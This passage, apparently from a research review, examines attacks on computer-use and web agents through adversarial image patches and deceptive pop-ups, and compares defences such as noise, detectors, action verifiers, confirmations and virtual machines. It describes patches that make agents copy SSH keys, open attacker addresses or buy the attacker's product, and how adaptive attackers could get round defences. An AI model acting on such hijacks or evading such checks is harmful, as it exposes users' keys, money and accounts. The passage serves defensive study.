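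Han and colleagues tested defences against WebMirage, an attack that makes an agent click on the attacker's item. They processed every product picture on the page, then counted the hijacked browser clicks and, separately, the tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Chameleon attack, tested random noise as a defence on pictures uploaded to a copy of the social network RedNote. They counted only outputs that exactly matched the target command and gave no figures for normal work. The table shows percentages.

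| Change to the pictures | Attack | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Normal tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | WebMirage | 91.9 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Blur, strength 1 | WebMirage | 91.9 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Noise of up to 8 levels | WebMirage | 91.9 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| Noise of up to 16 levels | WebMirage | 91.9 | 45.7 | 58.5 |
| Noise of up to 8 levels | Chameleon on LLaVA | 60.8 | 11.8 | Not given |
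| Noise of up to 8 levels | Chameleon on OS-Atlas | 26.4 | 1.1 | Not given |

Han and colleagues kept only normal tasks that the agents could complete without a defence, so the baseline completion rate was 100%. With blur, the agents still completed every task, but the attack worked more than four times out of five. The stronger noise reduced the attack's success rate by 46 percentage points and normal task completion by 42, so it protected users largely by making the agents much worse at their normal tasks.

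A general defence could harm the agent's performance more than this. Han and colleagues processed only the product pictures, so names, prices and buttons stayed sharp. If a patch could be anywhere on the screen, the agent would have to process all of it. Agents seem able to find buttons after mild processing, since compressing or blurring whole screenshots lowered the accuracy of Ran and Zhao's models by at most about five points. Those tests did not measure how well an agent reads a price in small print.

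Noise of up to 8 levels nearly stopped Chameleon on OS-Atlas but left WebMirage with a success rate of 81.4%. WebMirage resisted the noise better even though it had only half of Chameleon's perturbation budget. Much of the difference is probably due to their targets, since Chameleon needs an exact web address and WebMirage needs only a click. WebMirage also started from a much higher success rate, so its patches may have been able to weaken more before failing. If the difference in targets is the main reason, noise is more useful against forced commands than against manipulated choices.

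Zhang and colleagues assume that the website adds the noise when someone uploads a picture, and they point out that the noise visibly spoils photographs. An agent could add noise to its own screenshots instead, where no person would see it, but the noise would also cover text and buttons. If the agent added fresh noise to every screenshot, a wallpaper patch would get a new chance to work each time.

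The attackers in these tests did not prepare for the defence. An attacker who did could apply similar random changes while optimising the patch and minimise the average loss over them, just as Seip and Hein recovered part of their attack's success after compression. A prepared attacker would therefore probably achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

### Detectors

A detector leaves the screenshot unchanged and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. False alarms delay the agent, and they add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots, a task with 50 screenshots has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

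Detectors designed for other attacks may fail to detect a patch. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises WAInjectBench, an earlier comparison of detectors. Some of those detectors found explicit instructions and visible disturbances in the image but largely failed when the changes were too small to see.

Han and colleagues obtained a similar result with two detectors. WebSentinel searches the page's text for injected instructions. It reduced WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 86.5%, while the agent completed 98.6% of normal tasks. Consistency Check has a separate model describe the pictures and compares those descriptions with the agent's own reading of them. It reduced attack success only to 90.5%, and normal task completion to 92.5%. Neither detector is suited to WebMirage, which injects no text and doesn't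 need to change what the agent takes a picture to show.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Suppose a user wants to install tmux, and a patch on the page with the installation instructions has got past every earlier defence. The model has written a command that copies the user's SSH private key to another folder. Developers and users can still stop the command in several ways.

Aichberger and colleagues propose a verifier that checks the agent's next actions against the user's request before they run. The verifier doesn't receive the screenshot, so the patch can affect it only through the proposed actions. In the example, the verifier should let the agent open a terminal, which it needs to install tmux, but block it from copying the key, which has nothing to do with tmux.

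Without the screenshot, however, a verifier can't check an action against the page, so it helps less the closer the attacker's action is to the user's task. For example, the attacker might choose a command that installs a program from their own website. The command would look like part of the task, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the web address came from the real instructions.

The agent's software can also ask the user to confirm risky actions. If it shows the exact command, a user who reads it will probably refuse to let it copy a private key. But the command runs if the user has already approved terminal use for the whole session. It may also run if the software shows the model's description of the action instead of the command, since that description may be wrong.

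In the AgentHijack experiment, every attack used a terminal, so a confirmation step for terminal commands would have come before all 122 real effects. But the users' own tasks all needed a terminal too, so the step would also have interrupted those. Users who have approved many harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

Giving the agent its own account on the computer can protect the owner's private key without depending on anyone's judgement, because the operating system can deny that account access to the key. Copying the key then fails even if the patch works and the action parser accepts the command. However, the agent may need administrator rights to install tmux, and with those rights it can normally read every user's files, including the key.

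Running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, can prevent an attacker's command from copying the key, as long as the key isn't stored there. Aichberger and colleagues advise people not to use computer-use agents for now, or to run them only in tightly controlled environments such as virtual machines without sensitive data. If a patch fills the virtual machine's memory instead, the user can discard the machine and start a new one.

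Running the agent in a virtual machine makes it less useful. If the user asks for tmux, for example, the agent installs it on the virtual machine, which may not be where the user wanted it. Any files and logins the agent needs must also be on the virtual machine, where a hijacked agent can misuse them. This kind of isolation therefore does little against a worm that spreads through social media posts. An agent that runs a company's social media pages has to log in to them, and a patch that makes it repost the attacker's picture would work just as well from inside a virtual machine.

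The manipulated guitar purchase gets past all four measures. The user asked for a guitar and the agent is buying one, so the verifier finds no mismatch. The confirmation shows a real product at a real price, and the user may not know that the page offered a better one. The agent's account needs permission to pay for the agent to do its job, and the virtual machine doesn't prevent the purchase. A spending limit would cap the loss, but the agent would still buy the attacker's guitar.

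Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, protections at every stage between the web page and the computer. The agent's software would label the source of web content, check the model's output against the task, and apply special rules to terminal use, file copying, configuration changes and stopping services. Separate privileges, confirmations or an isolated environment would limit the damage, and the software would keep screenshots and logs for review.

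### Action checks in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested a verifier of the kind that Aichberger and colleagues propose. They used DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, to compare each action with the user's request and stop any that looked inconsistent or risky. On a copy of NetEase Cloud Music, the verifier reduced Chameleon's success rate against OS-Atlas from 43.8% to 36.4%, so it stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

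This is a weak result, given that the attack opens a web address the user never asked for. Perhaps a verifier without the screenshot can't tell whether opening a new address is a normal step in using the site. The verifier also blocked some harmless actions and required an extra model call at every step. The researchers gave no rate for these false alarms, but even a low one would matter. If a verifier wrongly blocked 2% of harmless actions, a 20-step task would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

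The same researchers added an instruction telling the agent to follow the user's request and ignore malicious instructions on the screen. On RedNote, this reduced the attack's success rate against LLaVA from 60.8% to 60.2%. The effect may be so small because the patch directly raises the probability of the attacker's command, without giving the model an instruction it could recognise and reject.

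Han and colleagues tested WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action before the agent carries it out. The success rate of the WebMirage attack stayed at 91.9%, and the agent's performance on normal work stayed at 100%. WebGuard did not stop the attack because clicking on a product is a low-risk action. A check on actions can therefore miss an attack that stays within the user's task.

Another defence specifically targets WebMirage, which optimises the picture for the short labels, such as A or B, that the attacker's item is likely to have. The defence replaces these labels with random six-character codes and changes them at every step. There are more than 16 million possible codes, so an attacker can't prepare for each one.

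In the shopping tasks, random codes reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, averaged over five models. But the share of normal tasks completed correctly fell from 100% to 15.9%. With Phi-3 Vision, the best-performing model, the agent completed 29.4% of normal tasks, and the attack succeeded 17.7% of the time. The attack may have failed largely because the models could hardly use the codes.

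Han and colleagues suggest that training could restore normal performance, but they don't know whether the protection would last. The models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model could probably copy a six-character code easily. But random codes probably wouldn't stop an attack like PRAC, which draws the agent's attention to a product without depending on its label.

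### The November 2026 benchmark

A defence that stops a known attack may fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this for web agents in November 2026. They built pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, but the screenshot doesn't show the address of that page or file.

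The researchers tested two agents, both built on the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B. The computer-use agent received only screenshots and clicked by coordinate, while the browser agent also received a list of page elements. Each agent visited each of 180 attack pages, based on ten real websites, three times. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the malicious file, typed into the attacker's sign-in page or granted permission to the attacker's page. The researchers judged this from the agents' actions and the test site's logs, not just from what the models wrote.

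They tested ten defences on the computer-use agent and eleven on the browser agent. WARD, SnapGuard and several simpler detectors look for malicious content. DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. The remaining defences add text to the agent's prompt. In-Context Defense adds examples of how to reason about an attack, and the others add warnings. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded against some of these defences. "Fixed" means that the attacker used the same pages against every defence.

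| Defence | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, larger version | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Warning taken from VPI-Bench | 96.5 | 99.1 | 89.4 | 96.7 |

Without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs on the computer-use agent and 89.3% on the browser agent. Most defences barely lowered these rates, though several almost completely stopped older pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task. SnapGuard seemed to do much better mostly because it was reacting to the plain appearance of the test pages. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on both agents, averaged over all defences.

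Under an adaptive attack, DeAction protected the browser agent better than any other defence except SnapGuard, whose advantage on fixed pages was artificial. But DeAction also blocked a lot of legitimate work. On harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. The detectors raised no false alarms on these pages.

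The researchers then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. After retraining, the fixed attacks failed in every run, but the detector also began to reject ordinary pop-ups. When the researchers replaced the malicious content with legitimate notices, its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser agent. The detector seems to have learned to reject pop-ups in general, not just malicious ones.

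This benchmark tests visible pop-ups and excludes altered pixels, so its evidence about hidden patches is indirect. Pop-ups are also easier to reuse across models. Those that worked on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded, on average, in 84% to 95% of runs on agents built on two other models, whereas patches that force commands have mostly failed on unrelated models.

DeAction's results are the most relevant to patches because DeAction judges the proposed action regardless of what caused it. Its false alarms would therefore be just as much of a problem in a defence against patches. But DeAction also receives the screenshot, and in the benchmark it ran on the same model as the agent, so a patch optimised for the agent would also be optimised for DeAction's model. An attacker might be able to optimise one patch to both force the command and get DeAction's approval, though that would be harder than forcing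 the command alone. A verifier that doesn't receive the screenshot avoids this risk.

### What developers report

Developers test their agents mainly against prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. Anthropic has published results for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0%. Anthropic's earlier safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% without safeguards to 1.9% with the improved ones.

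Agents that work through a graphical interface have been easier to attack. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

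If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach about 79%. It took 200, which suggests that attacks consistently failed in some scenarios and easily succeeded in others. An average success rate for single attempts can therefore hide tasks on which an attacker will almost certainly succeed.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent and typical of what the agent will face, the true attack success rate is probably below about 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder contrasts these results with OpenAI's view that prompt injection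 may never be fully solved.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic also ran separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use. The card's summary doesn't mention any test with optimised pixels.

A model that resists malicious written instructions may still be vulnerable to patches. It can learn to ignore a sentence because it comes from a web page and not from the user, but a patch contains no such sentence. The safety instruction that Zhang and colleagues tested made almost no difference to Chameleon.

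Developers of closed models can best test whether defences stop patches without harming the agent, because they have the weights. They could optimise patches directly against their own agents, first without safeguards and then with all of them switched on, and measure what the patches actually make the agents do and how well the agents do their normal work. If even these patches failed, that would be evidence that the models themselves resist patches and that their safety doesn't depend only on keeping the weights secret.
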